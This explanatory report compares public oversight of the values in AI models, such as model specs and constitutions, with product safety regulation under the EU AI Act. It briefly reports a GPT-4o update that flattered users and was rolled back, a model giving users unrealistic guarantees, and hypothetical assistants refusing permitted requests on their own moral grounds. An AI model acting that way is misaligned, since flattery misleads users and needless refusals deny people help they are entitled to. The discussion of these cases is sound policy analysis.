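# Public oversight of AI values compared with product safety regulation

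## What are a model's values, and what do "product safety" and "legitimacy" mean?

Public oversight of AI values is the idea that a political community, and not only the companies that build AI systems, should help decide the principles that guide widely used systems. Product safety regulation is an older and far more developed body of law. It sets requirements that a product must meet before a company may sell it, checks compliance through testing and documentation, and lets authorities order recalls and impose fines. Lawmakers can use this framework to regulate AI, as the European Union did in its AI Act.

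A safety regulator asks whether an AI system is dangerous or defective, while someone who argues from legitimacy asks who had the right to decide how the system behaves. Showing that the system works perfectly doesn't answer the second question.

The systems discussed here are mostly large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. In this report, a model's values are the principles, priorities and defaults that its developer trains or instructs it to act on. They affect, for example, when it refuses a request, how it weighs honesty against tact, and how it handles political questions. The term applies whenever a model behaves one way and its developer could have made it behave differently, whether or not the model cares about anything.

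### How values get into a model

In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, the developer adjusts the model until it predicts well what comes next in a huge body of text. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares the resulting model to a judge working from precedent, because it responds to a new prompt by extending patterns in older text. For example, it will most likely continue "Once upon a" with "time". But the most likely continuation is sometimes something the developer doesn't want, such as a recipe for methamphetamine. The developer therefore has to decide what it wants instead, and the larger developers now write these decisions down.

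The written document is a model specification, or spec. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, calls its own the Model Spec, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, calls its own a constitution. OpenAI published its current version on 29 October 2026 and says in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it reorganised the guidance around five values. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) lists the first as "Be faithful to human intent". In *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, Chan (2026) quotes this principle from Claude's constitution: "Claude only sincerely asserts things it believes to be true". Mowshowitz considers the two documents different in kind, with OpenAI mostly writing rules for action and Anthropic emphasising character and virtue.

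Few people would object to any of OpenAI's five values, as Mowshowitz remarks, but the values often conflict, and much of a spec's content is how it ranks them. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the ranking. Hard rules come first, and no user or outside developer can override them. They are mostly prohibitions, such as on behaviour that could contribute to a catastrophe or to direct physical harm. A larger set of defaults ranks below them and holds until someone changes them. The model may adjust its tone from context alone, but it should give up objectivity only on an explicit instruction. In one of OpenAI's worked examples, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The model should write the plan, and OpenAI counts it as a violation if the model first insists on an ethical justification. Another developer could reasonably have decided that case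 differently.

A document affects a model only once someone trains the model on it or according to it. OpenAI published the first version of its Model Spec in May 2024, in *Introducing the Model Spec*, and intended it as guidelines for the people who carry out reinforcement learning from human feedback. In that method, the model produces two or more answers to a prompt, and a person marks the best one. The developer uses many such comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to score answers so that the wider the gap between two scores, the more likely a person is to prefer the higher-scoring answer. The developer then adjusts the chatbot toward answers that score well. The scores reflect the raters' own tastes as well as the guidelines.

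In Anthropic's method, constitutional AI, a model does much of the judging by comparing answers against written principles. According to Chan, a former version of Claude's constitution told the model to prefer the response that most encouraged "freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood". The phrase echoes the first article of the United Nations' 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

Training does not always make a model behave as its developer intends. Chan notes that OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o, an earlier model, after noticing that it flattered users in a way that conflicted with the company's intentions. *SpecEval* (2025), a method for testing models against their developers' published specs, found that another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, gave users unrealistic guarantees where the relevant principle called for rational optimism. Newer models also fall short. In October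 2026, OpenAI admitted that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the revised Spec (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). A spec is therefore good evidence of what a developer wants but weaker evidence of what its model does.

The last route is the system prompt, the instructions and background that the model receives before the user types anything. It is easy to change, and the same model can run with many different ones. Chan gives an example from Grok 4, a model made by Elon Musk's company xAI. The system prompt for the chat product included an instruction to "pursue a truth-seeking, non-partisan viewpoint" when a user tried to force a partisan answer to a subjective political question. The system prompt for the API, the interface through which other companies build on the model, did not include that instruction. Two people could therefore ask the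 same model the same political question under different instructions, and they might not know it.

In its "red-line principles", OpenAI promises never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, and Mowshowitz found those principles unchanged in the October 2026 revision. In the October 2025 version of the Spec, OpenAI (2025) encouraged outside developers to follow the same principles but did not require it, subject to its usage policies. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI generally writes the Spec and trains the model to respect its boundaries, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the work within the limits that both set.

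### Safety before the sale, liability after the harm

Product safety regulation follows much the same sequence for very different goods. For a toy meant for children under three, someone first has to identify the hazards, such as a small part coming loose and blocking the child's airway. A legislature or agency, often with help from a standards body, then turns the hazard into a requirement. American rules test for this one with a small cylinder about the size of a toddler's fully expanded throat. The toy fails if it, or any piece that breaks off it, fits entirely inside.

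A laboratory then drops, twists and pulls the toy to imitate rough play, and checks whether any pieces that break off fit inside the cylinder. The manufacturer documents the results so that an inspector can see why it declared the toy safe. After the sale, the manufacturer must still report serious dangers that emerge, and authorities investigate complaints and take samples from the market. If the toy turns out to choke children anyway, it is recalled. Shops stop selling it, and buyers get a repair, a replacement or a refund.

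The cylinder works well as a requirement partly because everyone agrees that choking is a harm. People do argue about how much risk safety rules should tolerate and how much money a further reduction is worth, and those are value judgements too. But they usually agree on what counts as harm, and injury figures can change their minds. Some of what developers put in their specs is similar. OpenAI's hard rules against helping with catastrophic or physical harm could be read as a list of hazards, and a tester can try to make the model break them. OpenAI's default of objectivity is harder to treat this way, because people who agree on all the facts may still disagree about what an objective answer would be.

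Liability applies after a product has caused harm. The injured person sues, and if the claim succeeds, the court orders the company to pay compensation. The claimant normally has to show an injury, a causal link to the product, and either fault in the company's conduct or a defect in the product. Roughly, a product is defective when it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, or when the risks of its design outweigh the benefits. The prospect of paying compensation gives companies a reason to guard against dangers, including those that no regulator has thought of. However, a court can rule only after someone sues over a harm that the law recognises.

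### Two senses of legitimacy

Legitimacy is the rightfulness of power, and writers use the word in two easily confused senses. In the normative sense, power is legitimate if it meets some moral standard, such as having the consent of the people subject to it or following a fair and democratic procedure, whether or not they think it does. In the sociological sense, power is legitimate if the people subject to it believe it is rightful. An observer can find out whether they believe this without judging whether they are correct.

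The sociological sense goes back to Max Weber, who held that modern states rest on a general belief that rule-bound institutions are proper. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, applies it to AI and, following the political theorist David Beetham, defines legitimacy as a widespread belief among those subject to power that its holders exercise it rightfully. Beetham himself was wary of reducing legitimacy to opinion. On his account, it also depends on whether people could justify the power by beliefs they actually hold.

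Either kind of legitimacy can exist without the other. A ruler who controls the newspapers may enjoy sincere devotion that, by most moral standards, he doesn't deserve. A court may follow a scrupulously fair procedure and still find that half the country rejects its authority. Similarly, an AI developer could have millions of contented users even though no one ever authorised it to set the rules, or it could use rules written by a carefully chosen citizens' panel that the wider public distrusts.

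Abiri distinguishes legitimacy from alignment, the technical work of making models pursue the right objectives and behave safely. A developer could succeed completely at alignment and still have to justify its right to choose those objectives. OpenAI, for example, says that anyone at the company can propose changes to its Model Spec, that dozens of employees have contributed text, and that a group drawn from several departments approves the final version. Outsiders can send in comments, and OpenAI reports that many changes came from public feedback. Whether this procedure gives the company a right to set rules for everyone who uses its models is a normative question. A survey could help answer the sociological question of whether those users accept it. Advocates of public authorship find such a procedure insufficient. They want the rules to be adopted and revised by institutions that a political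 community recognises as speaking for it.

### Should the country admit more immigrants?

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether their country should admit more immigrants. The developer can have the model decline to take a side, present several views, or argue for one. If the model invented a figure for last year's arrivals, that would be an ordinary error, and a tester with the official statistics could catch it. But if every factual statement in the answer is true, none of the three responses is a malfunction, because the model is doing what its developer built it to do.

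Each answer reflects a value choice. A developer that has its model decline has judged immigration too contested for the help users get with other questions. It may have good reasons, since one model making the same argument in millions of conversations could shift a country's politics. If the model argues for one side, the choice is obvious, and the developer has accepted that risk or even wants the influence.

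Even when an answer presents several views, someone has to decide which views to include, in what order and at what length. An answer about immigration that begins with wages reads differently from one that begins with refugees. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025) proposes asking people on each side whether an answer fairly represents their view, then choosing the answer with the highest approval that all sides can reach at once. If one draft satisfies 90 per cent of those who want more immigration and 40 per cent of those who want less, while another satisfies 60 per cent of each, the rule selects the second.

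That test is workable, though its proponents admit that it will not always give an ideal result. It also involves choices, such as giving a side with a tenth of the population the same weight as one with nine tenths. Would-be immigrants, who have the most at stake, have no say unless whoever runs the survey includes them.

More information would not necessarily lead people to agree on these questions. Immigration is a standard case of reasonable disagreement, meaning disagreement about values that persists among informed people reasoning in good faith. A more intelligent model would not remove the need to choose either. OpenAI writes in its account of the Spec that "intelligence alone does not tell you what tradeoffs to make" on ethics and values.

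OpenAI's wording has changed over time. In May 2024 its principles included assuming an objective point of view and not trying to change anyone's mind. By early 2025 the company had added a ban on steering users through selective emphasis or omission, according to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update*. Under the October 2026 revision, Constantin reports, the model can take a side when asked and should otherwise approach questions objectively. It is not obvious which part of that rule covers the immigration question, because a user who asks whether the country should admit more people may want the model's opinion or help forming their own.

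## What does the legitimacy argument ask for that safety regulation does not?

OpenAI changed its rule on political opinions at least twice between May 2024 and October 2026, and made each decision itself. A safety regulator would have had little reason to intervene, since the changes did not obviously make ChatGPT more likely to injure anyone. Someone who argues from legitimacy could prefer the newest rule and still object, because nobody representing the public had to approve it.

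The argument behind that objection draws on several writers and runs roughly as follows:

1. AI models shape what very many people can learn and do.
2. The rules that models follow embody contestable values.
3. Private companies write those rules.
4. Good performance does not give a company the right to set them.
5. So a public should have a part in setting them.

The first three claims are largely factual, and the fourth is moral. The conclusion also depends on the unstated assumption that if companies lack the right to set the rules, a public has it. Someone could equally conclude that each user should choose.

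### How much power models have

*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than a billion people use standalone AI systems every month and that Google's AI search summaries reach more than two billion. Wide use alone doesn't show that AI companies have power over people, since billions of people also use ballpoint pens and pen makers don't govern them.

In *Automatic Authorities*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2024) says that one agent has power over another when it can significantly affect the other's interests, options, beliefs and desires, and the other can't do the same to it. Chatbots and image generators fit this definition. When an image generator refuses to draw a celebrity, it removes one of the user's options, and the user has nowhere to appeal. Developers describe such refusals as aligning the model with human values. Lazar partly agrees, but says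 the developer is also using the model to govern its users.

For Lazar, how much this matters depends on how strongly the power affects a person, how much of their life it covers, and how many people it reaches. A chatbot's effect on any one user is usually small, but chatbots answer questions about nearly everything, and a few companies run the most popular ones. Lazar imagines an evenly divided electorate in which someone can shift each voter's views by a fraction of a per cent. No voter would notice the shift, but it could decide the election. The claim that models have power is therefore more convincing for whole populations than for individuals.

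### Which values people dispute

Not every rule in a spec is contestable. *What Do We Want From AI?* (Nelson, 2026) cites policy scholar Barry Bozeman's survey of more than 2,000 US citizens, in which over 90 per cent supported freedom of speech, gender equality and physical safety, and over 80 per cent supported privacy and access to health care. Nelson traces agencies such as the US Food and Drug Administration to such near-consensus values, so safety regulation rests on values too. People agree less when they have to apply a value. Nelson remarks that everyone supports fairness in the abstract, but that people disagree vehemently about affirmative action.

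In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark of Anthropic use this difference to decide which standards a government can leave to private experts. Their example is steam boilers, which used to explode on riverboats and kill people. In 1836 the Franklin Institute, a private body, developed safety standards for boilers. The standards didn't need a public vote because everyone already agreed that boilers should not explode.

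In 2021 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a private network of national standards bodies, published a report on statistical measures of bias in AI. No system can satisfy every statistical definition of fairness at once, so an engineer who picks one takes a side in a political dispute. In other settings, regulators, judges and juries decide what counts as discrimination, and they are ultimately accountable to the public.

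Hadfield and Clark describe a democratic deficit, in which governments let private actors who don't answer to the public decide political trade-offs. They also find a technical deficit, because laws require AI to be fair or robust without specifying what to measure. No test of a chatbot's fairness is as precise as the cylinder used to check toys for small parts. ISO also charges for access to its standards, and Hadfield and Clark paid about $2,500 for fourteen of them under a licence that forbade sharing.

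Hadfield and Clark object to private bodies making these choices at all, so opening ISO's committees to the public wouldn't satisfy them. They want governments to make the value choices by setting required outcomes. Licensed private regulators would choose the methods and compete to achieve those outcomes, and AI companies would have to buy their services. The proposal shows that the legitimacy argument also applies within safety regulation, wherever a technical standard settles a political question.

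### Who writes the rules now

Developers write the specs, within any limits the law sets, though some have asked the public for help. Anthropic recruited about 1,000 people in the US to propose and vote on rules for Claude. Caputo reports that the model trained on the public's rules performed at least as well as the comparison model.

Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, doubt that such exercises move much power out of the company. The company decides who takes part and which questions they discuss, can leave out whatever threatens its commercial plans, and judges which recommendations are feasible. Cohen and Suzor think that people outside the company must be able to organise, get information from independent sources, and challenge decisions before someone who did not make them.

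### Why good results may not be enough

Lazar argues that power must meet three standards, which he calls "what", "how" and "who". It should serve justified ends, follow proper procedures, and be held by people with the authority to exercise it. On this view, a company can't justify its power only by showing that its rules work well.

Lazar's example comes from the COVID-19 pandemic, when phones could help find people who had been near an infected person. An app that worked closely with human contact tracers would probably have been most effective, but it could have created a central database of people's contacts. Apple and Google controlled the Bluetooth protocol that any such app needed, and they chose a decentralised design that could not support the human tracers. Lazar sets aside whether they weighed privacy against health correctly. He objects that two companies made the choice for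 everyone when democratic countries had public health authorities to make it.

The example is persuasive partly because a public body already had a clear claim to decide the question. No ministry has an equally clear claim to decide how a chatbot discusses immigration, and many people would be alarmed if one tried.

Private businesses also make value judgements for large audiences. A newspaper editor decides what goes on the front page, and hardly anyone thinks readers should elect the editor. Lazar's view allows for this, because he holds that the more important an institution is in people's lives, the stronger the case that authority over it should come from them. The fourth claim is therefore strong for a model that has become a country's main source of information and weak for a chatbot that few people use. Lazar also concedes that enough good might outweigh the objection to unauthorised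 power, although it would not remove it.

Could a developer avoid the problem by finding the correct values and building them in? Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, thinks not. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) argues that even someone who had found the true moral theory could not convince everyone else by evidence and reason alone. Building it into a powerful technology would impose it on people who reasonably disagree. He therefore looks for principles that people with different beliefs can regard as fair, and he considers three ways to find them:

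- **Existing agreement.** People may support the same principles for different reasons, as they do with human rights. Rights against violence have wide support but leave many questions open. Rights to goods such as health care would give a model more guidance but have less support.
- **The veil of ignorance.** This thought experiment, from the philosopher John Rawls, asks what people would choose if they didn't know their own beliefs or position in society. Gabriel expects that they would want safe systems, and he suggests more tentatively that they would want human control and benefits for the worst off.
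- **Voting and deliberation.** Mathematical results show that any rule for consistently combining individual rankings violates some mild condition of reasonableness. But voting can show that people have actually endorsed the principles, which Gabriel thinks can make them binding in a way they otherwise would not be.

The search for fair principles does not by itself require the public to write them, because a company's own philosophers could reason behind the veil of ignorance without consulting anyone. Gabriel later came closer to requiring public involvement when he proposed, in a 2025 talk at the University of Oxford, that AI should follow the principles that fair processes produce.

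### Abiri's three principles

Lazar and Gabriel are mainly concerned with legitimacy in the normative sense. Abiri uses the sociological sense and wants law to pursue public acceptance as its own aim, alongside alignment. He thinks even a perfectly benevolent AI could provoke a political crisis if people did not accept its makers' right to set the rules.

Abiri's main evidence is social media. Platforms made it much easier to publish, organise and reach an audience, yet people came to question why a handful of companies should control who gets heard. The companies then risked losing users and facing tighter regulation. Meta, which owns Facebook, set up an Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews content decisions and publishes its reasons. Abiri thinks such procedures can make moderation less arbitrary. However, they can justify only how Meta uses its power, and people also wanted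 to know why Meta should have it.

The precedent is less clear than Abiri suggests, because social media also did serious harm. Tang (2025), in *AI Alignment Cannot Be Top-Down*, recalls that Facebook failed to stem military-run disinformation that fuelled attacks on the Rohingya in Myanmar. Anger about that failure is partly about the platform's performance. Tang blames the failure on a small group trying to govern billions of posts across many cultures, so complaints about performance and legitimacy may share a cause. But we can't tell from this history whether people would have rebelled against a platform that did no harm.

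From this experience and from earlier research on legitimacy, Abiri derives three principles:

**Integration** means making the rules in institutions that people already recognise as entitled to make them. For a government's own AI systems, this would mean statutes or agency rules. For a private chatbot, it could mean an industry code that a regulator supervises, or rules from a professional body with public duties. The institution would publish its reasons, revise the rules on a schedule, and be required to respond to petitions for change.

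**Familiarity** means that ordinary people can find the rules, understand what the system does and roughly predict the results. Abiri recommends a plain-language rulebook in one fixed place, with advance notice of major changes and a log of earlier ones. The explanations should also take a form that each country's public trusts, since countries differ in how they test public claims. He warns that simply publishing more documents can confuse people.

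**Contestation** means a person affected by a consequential decision can get an impartial review by a published deadline. The reviewer needs access to the relevant records, and there must be a way to correct the outcome. Appeals should also lead to changes in the rules. Abiri relies on the psychologist Tom Tyler, who found that people accept even unfavourable decisions more readily when an authority listens to them, treats them with respect and explains itself.

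OpenAI's Model Spec does fairly well on familiarity, because anyone can read it and see when it changed. It does worse on contestation. A user who thinks it treats immigration unfairly can send in a comment, but OpenAI decides what to do about it. It fails on integration, because no outside institution adopts its rules. These shortcomings would remain even if OpenAI had an excellent safety record.

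A weakness of aiming for acceptance is that the appearance of legal process can win it even if the public has no part in writing the rules. Abiri warns against consultations and appeals that change nothing, but if acceptance is the aim, these might achieve it as well as real reform, provided they are convincing. Anyone who wants the power to be rightful as well as accepted still needs a moral argument such as Lazar's.

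### Nobody has to use a chatbot

The claim that an AI developer rules anyone sounds exaggerated, because users who dislike a model's values can stop using it. Steingrüber and Baum (2025) take this objection seriously in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*. They distinguish authority, which gives people reasons to obey, from coercion, which restricts what people are free to do. They concentrate on coercion because chatbots rarely give orders.

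Suppose a shopping assistant refuses to buy meat on moral grounds. If customers can easily use another assistant or buy the meat themselves, it coerces them no more than a supermarket that sells only vegan food. But if that assistant has become the standard way to shop and is hard to avoid, the people who chose its values may be coercing customers through it.

The objection therefore depends on the market, and it suggests a remedy without public authorship, which is to ensure that people can always choose between differently aligned systems. *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance*, a 2026 paper, is one attempt to measure how much choice they have now. It profiled 23 leading models on safety, helpfulness, honesty, autonomy and equity. OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 had nearly identical profiles, with the most weight on safety and none on autonomy. This shows that people can switch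 models and still get nearly the same values, but since both models came from one company, it doesn't show that the whole market is uniform.

Laukkonen and colleagues would let individuals and communities decide what goals a system should pursue for them. This protects people who disagree with the majority, but someone still has to decide which options to offer. Choice also doesn't help people who are affected by a model that someone else uses. If chatbots swing an election in the way Lazar imagines, the result binds voters who have never used one. Letting people choose is therefore a good answer to the claim that a chatbot rules its user, but not to the claim that a few companies can influence a whole society.

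### The public can be wrong

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, argue that a legitimate process can still produce bad norms, and they warn against training models to match people's preferences. They note that roughly 30 per cent of adults worldwide believe that bringing up a child properly requires physical punishment, and that 67 countries criminalise consensual same-sex sexual activity. They want developers to aim for competence within fixed limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, even where a majority would prefer something else.

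Supporters of public authorship can agree that a legitimate process may produce bad norms, since they already hold that good norms can come from a process with no legitimacy. They can also reply that democracies don't simply enact survey results. As Cohen and Suzor point out, constitutional rights restrain majorities. Kazeev and Phan's limits also leave many questions open. They accept that neither side is straightforwardly correct about, say, economic growth versus conservation, and they want models to adapt to such differences. An accurate, honest and lawful answer about immigration could still favour either side. Kazeev and Phan's objection still shows that public authorship needs limits, especially since a government could abuse it to promote its own views.

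### Democratic alignment can coerce too

If a large majority chooses a model's values, the minority has to live with values it rejects. Why is that better than living with a company's choice?

Steingrüber and Baum approach this question through what they call a justificatory gap. If someone could prove that a model's constraints were correct, the proof would justify imposing them. No such proof is available, because reasonable people disagree about what is right and even about whether objective answers exist. Democratic approaches try to fill the gap with a political justification, namely that everyone affected had a say. To succeed, Steingrüber and Baum argue, their supporters have to show four things:

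1. A model's constraints can coerce people.
2. That coercion would be unjustified.
3. A democratic procedure would justify it.
4. Experts could not prevent or justify it in some other way.

They find problems with all four. On the third, for example, any vote needs rules, such as giving everyone an equal vote, and some people may reasonably reject those rules. A vote on the rules would need rules too. The organisers could instead look for principles that everybody accepts, but those may be too thin to guide a model. Any principles the organisers add would again coerce the people who disagree with them.

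On the fourth, experts could use a decision rule called maximising expected choiceworthiness. They assign each moral theory a probability, score each option under each theory, multiply each score by the theory's probability, and add up the results for each option. Suppose they assign 70 per cent to a theory under which a refusal scores 2, and 30 per cent to one under which it scores −10. The refusal's total is 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × (−10) = −1.6, so an option that scores 0 under both theories would beat it. But people who disagree about morality will probably also disagree about the probabilities and scores.

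Condorcet's jury theorem offers a mathematical argument for democracy. If voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the probability that the majority is right approaches certainty as the number of voters grows. For example, if each voter has a 60 per cent chance of being right on a yes-or-no question, a majority of 101 voters is right about 98 per cent of the time. However, real voters influence one another, and the theorem assumes that a correct answer exists, which is part of what people are unsure about. Experts could also vote among themselves and claim the same benefit.

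Steingrüber and Baum conclude that neither experts nor the public may be enough on their own. They suggest combining expert judgement with public input on selected matters, along with safeguards against monopolies and against systems that all have the same values. They leave open who should make which decisions.

Taiwan has tried combining public deliberation with ordinary lawmaking. After a wave of AI-generated investment scams, it texted 200,000 random people to ask what to do. Then 447 citizens, chosen to mirror the population, deliberated in groups of ten. Parliament unanimously supported new laws within months, and Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, reports that the scam advertisements had gone by 2025. But hardly anyone defends fraud, so an assembly on how chatbots should discuss relations with China would be a much harder test.

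These objections defeat the claim that a public vote is enough to justify the rules to everyone, but not the weaker claim that the public should have a part in setting them, which doesn't require the public to decide everything. Existing democracies never fully solved the problem of who authorised the first vote either. They rely on institutions that most people already accept, and Abiri's principle of integration would extend that practical solution to AI.

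### The two models of regulation compared

An AI system can be overseen effectively even if the public had no part in choosing its values. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) therefore grades accountability and legitimacy separately. Accountability depends on whether an independent forum can obtain information, debate it and impose consequences. The top grade for legitimacy requires democratic authorisation and reasons that people with different beliefs could accept. The table below compares the pure forms of safety regulation and the legitimacy model, although actual laws can combine them.

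| | Product safety regulation | Regulation for legitimacy |
|---|---|---|
| **Question asked** | Is the system dangerous or defective? | Who had the right to decide how it behaves? |
| **Object regulated** | The product and its risks | The way its rules are adopted, explained and revised |
| **Standard** | Technical requirements or an acceptable level of risk | Recognised authorship, understandable reasons and a real chance to challenge decisions |
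| **Decision-maker** | A legislature or agency, often with private standards bodies | An institution that people recognise as speaking for them, with expert advice |
| **Evidence** | Test results, technical documents and reports of harm | Records of who adopted each rule and why, results of appeals, and surveys of public acceptance |
| **Remedy** | Recall, repair, fines or compensation | A fresh decision, or a change to the rule |
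| **What compliance proves** | The product meets the safety requirements, whoever chose its values | The rules have a recognised source and people can challenge them, whether or not the rules are wise or the product is safe |

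## How does product safety law treat an AI system?

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, is the world's first comprehensive law on AI. Lawmakers modelled most of it on the rules for products such as toys, lifts and medical devices, but they also wanted it to protect fundamental rights such as privacy and equal treatment. The Act therefore shows how product safety law handles questions that nobody can settle by measuring a hazard.

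### Why the EU treated AI as a product

The EU can pass laws only where its member states have given it the power by treaty. They have given it broad power over their common market, but no general power to legislate on fundamental rights. The AI Act rests mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the EU harmonise national laws so that this market works properly. A few rules on biometric systems rest on Article 16, which covers data protection. If France and Poland each wrote their own rules for hiring software, a developer would have to satisfy both to sell in both countries. One regulation for all 27 member states removes that obstacle.

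The first article of the EU AI Act mentions the functioning of the market and the uptake of trustworthy AI before health, safety and fundamental rights. In *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*, law professors Kaminski and Selbst suggest that the EU may have regulated first mainly in the hope of attracting AI business, and only secondarily to protect its citizens.

Article 114 did not require the EU to model the AI Act on product safety law. The Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, has the same legal basis and works quite differently. The product safety model was attractive partly for practical reasons. Almada, in *The EU AI Act in a Global Perspective*, points to the expertise and institutions Europe had built over decades of product safety work.

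The EU's general scheme for product safety, the New Legislative Framework, works much like the toy rules described earlier. After products are sold, national market surveillance authorities look out for dangerous ones. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) explains that the regulation giving these authorities their powers over a "product" now applies to every AI system that the Act covers.

### The tiers

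The Act regulates AI mainly by use, with stricter rules for riskier uses. The European Commission's *AI Act* page distinguishes four levels of risk, and the high-risk level has two branches with different starting dates. The dates below include the changes made by the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the AI Omnibus.

| Tier | Examples | Main rule | Applies from |
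|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | Social scoring, emotion recognition at work | Nobody may sell these systems or use them in these ways | 2 February 2025, or 2 December 2026 for the newest ban |
| High-risk, stand-alone | Hiring tools, exam scoring, credit scoring | Risk management, documentation, human oversight and other duties | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk, embedded in regulated products | AI safety components in surgical robots | Similar duties, which the manufacturer meets as part of the product's existing checks | 2 August 2028 |
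| Transparency duties | Chatbots, deepfakes | Tell people that they are dealing with AI or its output | 2 August 2026 |
| Everything else | Spam filters | Almost no specific duties, but voluntary codes | – |

The transparency duties apply even to systems that pose little danger. A developer must make sure people know when they are talking to a chatbot, and must mark generated images, audio, video and text in a form that machines can detect. Developers of generators on the market before August 2026 had until 2 December to add the marks.

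Whether a system is high-risk usually depends on the purpose its developer intends for it. Software for ranking job applicants or influencing how people vote is high-risk. A general chatbot normally has neither purpose, so the high-risk rules don't cover its answers about immigration, even if many voters read them. If an employer adapts the chatbot to rank CVs, the rules apply and the employer takes on the developer's duties. Lawmakers added separate rules for the general-purpose models behind such chatbots after ChatGPT appeared during the drafting of the Act.

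### A hiring tool from design to recall

Under the Act, for example, a company that develops software to read CVs and score applicants is the provider, and an employer that uses the software is the deployer.

The provider first works out whether its system is high-risk. Some recruitment software is exempt, for example if it only performs a narrow procedural task such as putting CVs into a common format. A provider that decides its system is exempt must document and register that decision. The exemption never covers systems that profile people, so scoring software doesn't qualify.

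The next step is risk management. The provider lists the foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, in normal use and in misuse it could reasonably predict. For example, the software might mark down people with career gaps, many of whom were looking after children. The Act defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity, so the provider estimates both. It must then reduce the remaining risk to an "acceptable" level and test the system.

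The rules on data governance require training data that is relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. The data must also suit the people employers will use the system on. Software trained on the past decisions of a firm that hired few women could learn to score women lower. Finding this kind of bias may require sensitive data such as applicants' ethnicity, which providers may use only when strictly necessary and under strict safeguards.

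The software's provider and the employer using it share responsibility for human oversight. The provider designs the software so that a person can supervise it, and tells employers how much supervision it needs. The employer must follow those instructions and choose a supervisor with the necessary competence, training and authority. As Kaminski and Selbst observe, this leaves the company that sells the software to decide how closely its customers must check the software.

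Before the sale, the provider carries out a conformity assessment, which covers its quality management, technical documentation and plan for monitoring the software afterwards. The provider of a hiring tool can do the whole assessment itself, whereas AI in a medical device often needs an outside assessor. Critics complain that the Act checks threats to rights less strictly than threats to safety. However, the Act also allows self-assessment for AI in critical infrastructure, where safety is at risk, and Kaminski and Selbst found this even more surprising.

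The provider then signs a declaration of compliance, registers the system in an EU database and adds the CE mark, which also appears on toys sold in Europe. On a hiring tool, the mark means that the provider has declared that the software complies, whether or not any public authority has looked at it.

After the sale, the provider must monitor how the software performs and keep its documents for ten years in case an authority asks for them. Employers must keep the software's logs, usually for at least six months. They must also tell applicants about its use and report serious incidents. A market surveillance authority that finds the software breaks the rules can order the provider to correct, withdraw or recall it. Fines for breaching these duties can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of annual turnover, generally whichever is higher.

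A rejected applicant can ask the employer to explain the system's part in the decision and can complain to the authority. But the Act gives the applicant no right to sue the provider. It also doesn't require the provider to ask applicants what scoring method they would consider fair.

### What the Omnibus delayed

None of these high-risk duties binds the provider yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union used the Omnibus to postpone them until December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for embedded ones. The recitals, which set out a law's purposes, attribute the delay to late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities. The Omnibus also moved AI in machinery out of the Act's main regime, so machinery law will set the detailed requirements.

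The postponement will have effects long after 2027, because if the provider puts its hiring tool on the market before 2 December 2027, the tool stays outside the high-risk rules until its design changes significantly. Until then, the provider can keep selling the same version. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if they haven't changed.

### Who decides what AI may never do

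Lawmakers made their value judgements most openly in Article 5 of the Act, which bans practices such as social scoring, predicting from a person's profile alone whether they will commit a crime, and indiscriminately scraping images from the internet to build facial recognition databases. Kaminski and Selbst point out that elected lawmakers, not private experts, chose these bans and put them in the Act's main text, where they are hard to change.

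The list is less principled than this might suggest. Kaminski and Selbst think it mostly responds to news stories, and they nickname the rule on social scoring the "let's-not-be China ban". Some of its distinctions are also narrow, and lawmakers could not have derived them from test results. An employer may not use AI to read its workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, but a shop may use it on customers if it follows the high-risk rules. Police may not normally run facial recognition on live cameras in public places, but they may run it on recordings under the same high-risk rules.

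The newest ban took effect on 2 December 2026. It covers AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban applies to apps made for this purpose. It also applies to a general image generator if users can predictably and repeatedly produce such images without significant technical changes, and its developer has not taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent this. One measure suggested in the recitals is "refusal training", or training a model to decline certain requests.

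Here product safety law does cover a model's values. The European Parliament and the member states' ministers decided what an image generator must not do, a kind of rule that developers otherwise write in their specs. They also considered how the ban could restrict freedom of expression, and exempted cartoonish images and images made with the person's consent. Lazar's example of unaccountable power was an image generator that refuses to draw a celebrity. When a generator refuses because of this ban, a user can find out who made the rule and vote against them.

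### What counts as an acceptable risk

Most of the Act's requirements are much vaguer than the bans. Suppose the hiring tool wrongly rejects 3 per cent of qualified applicants without a disability and 5 per cent of those with one. The provider could reduce the gap further, but the tool might then make more mistakes elsewhere or be less useful. Initially, the provider has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

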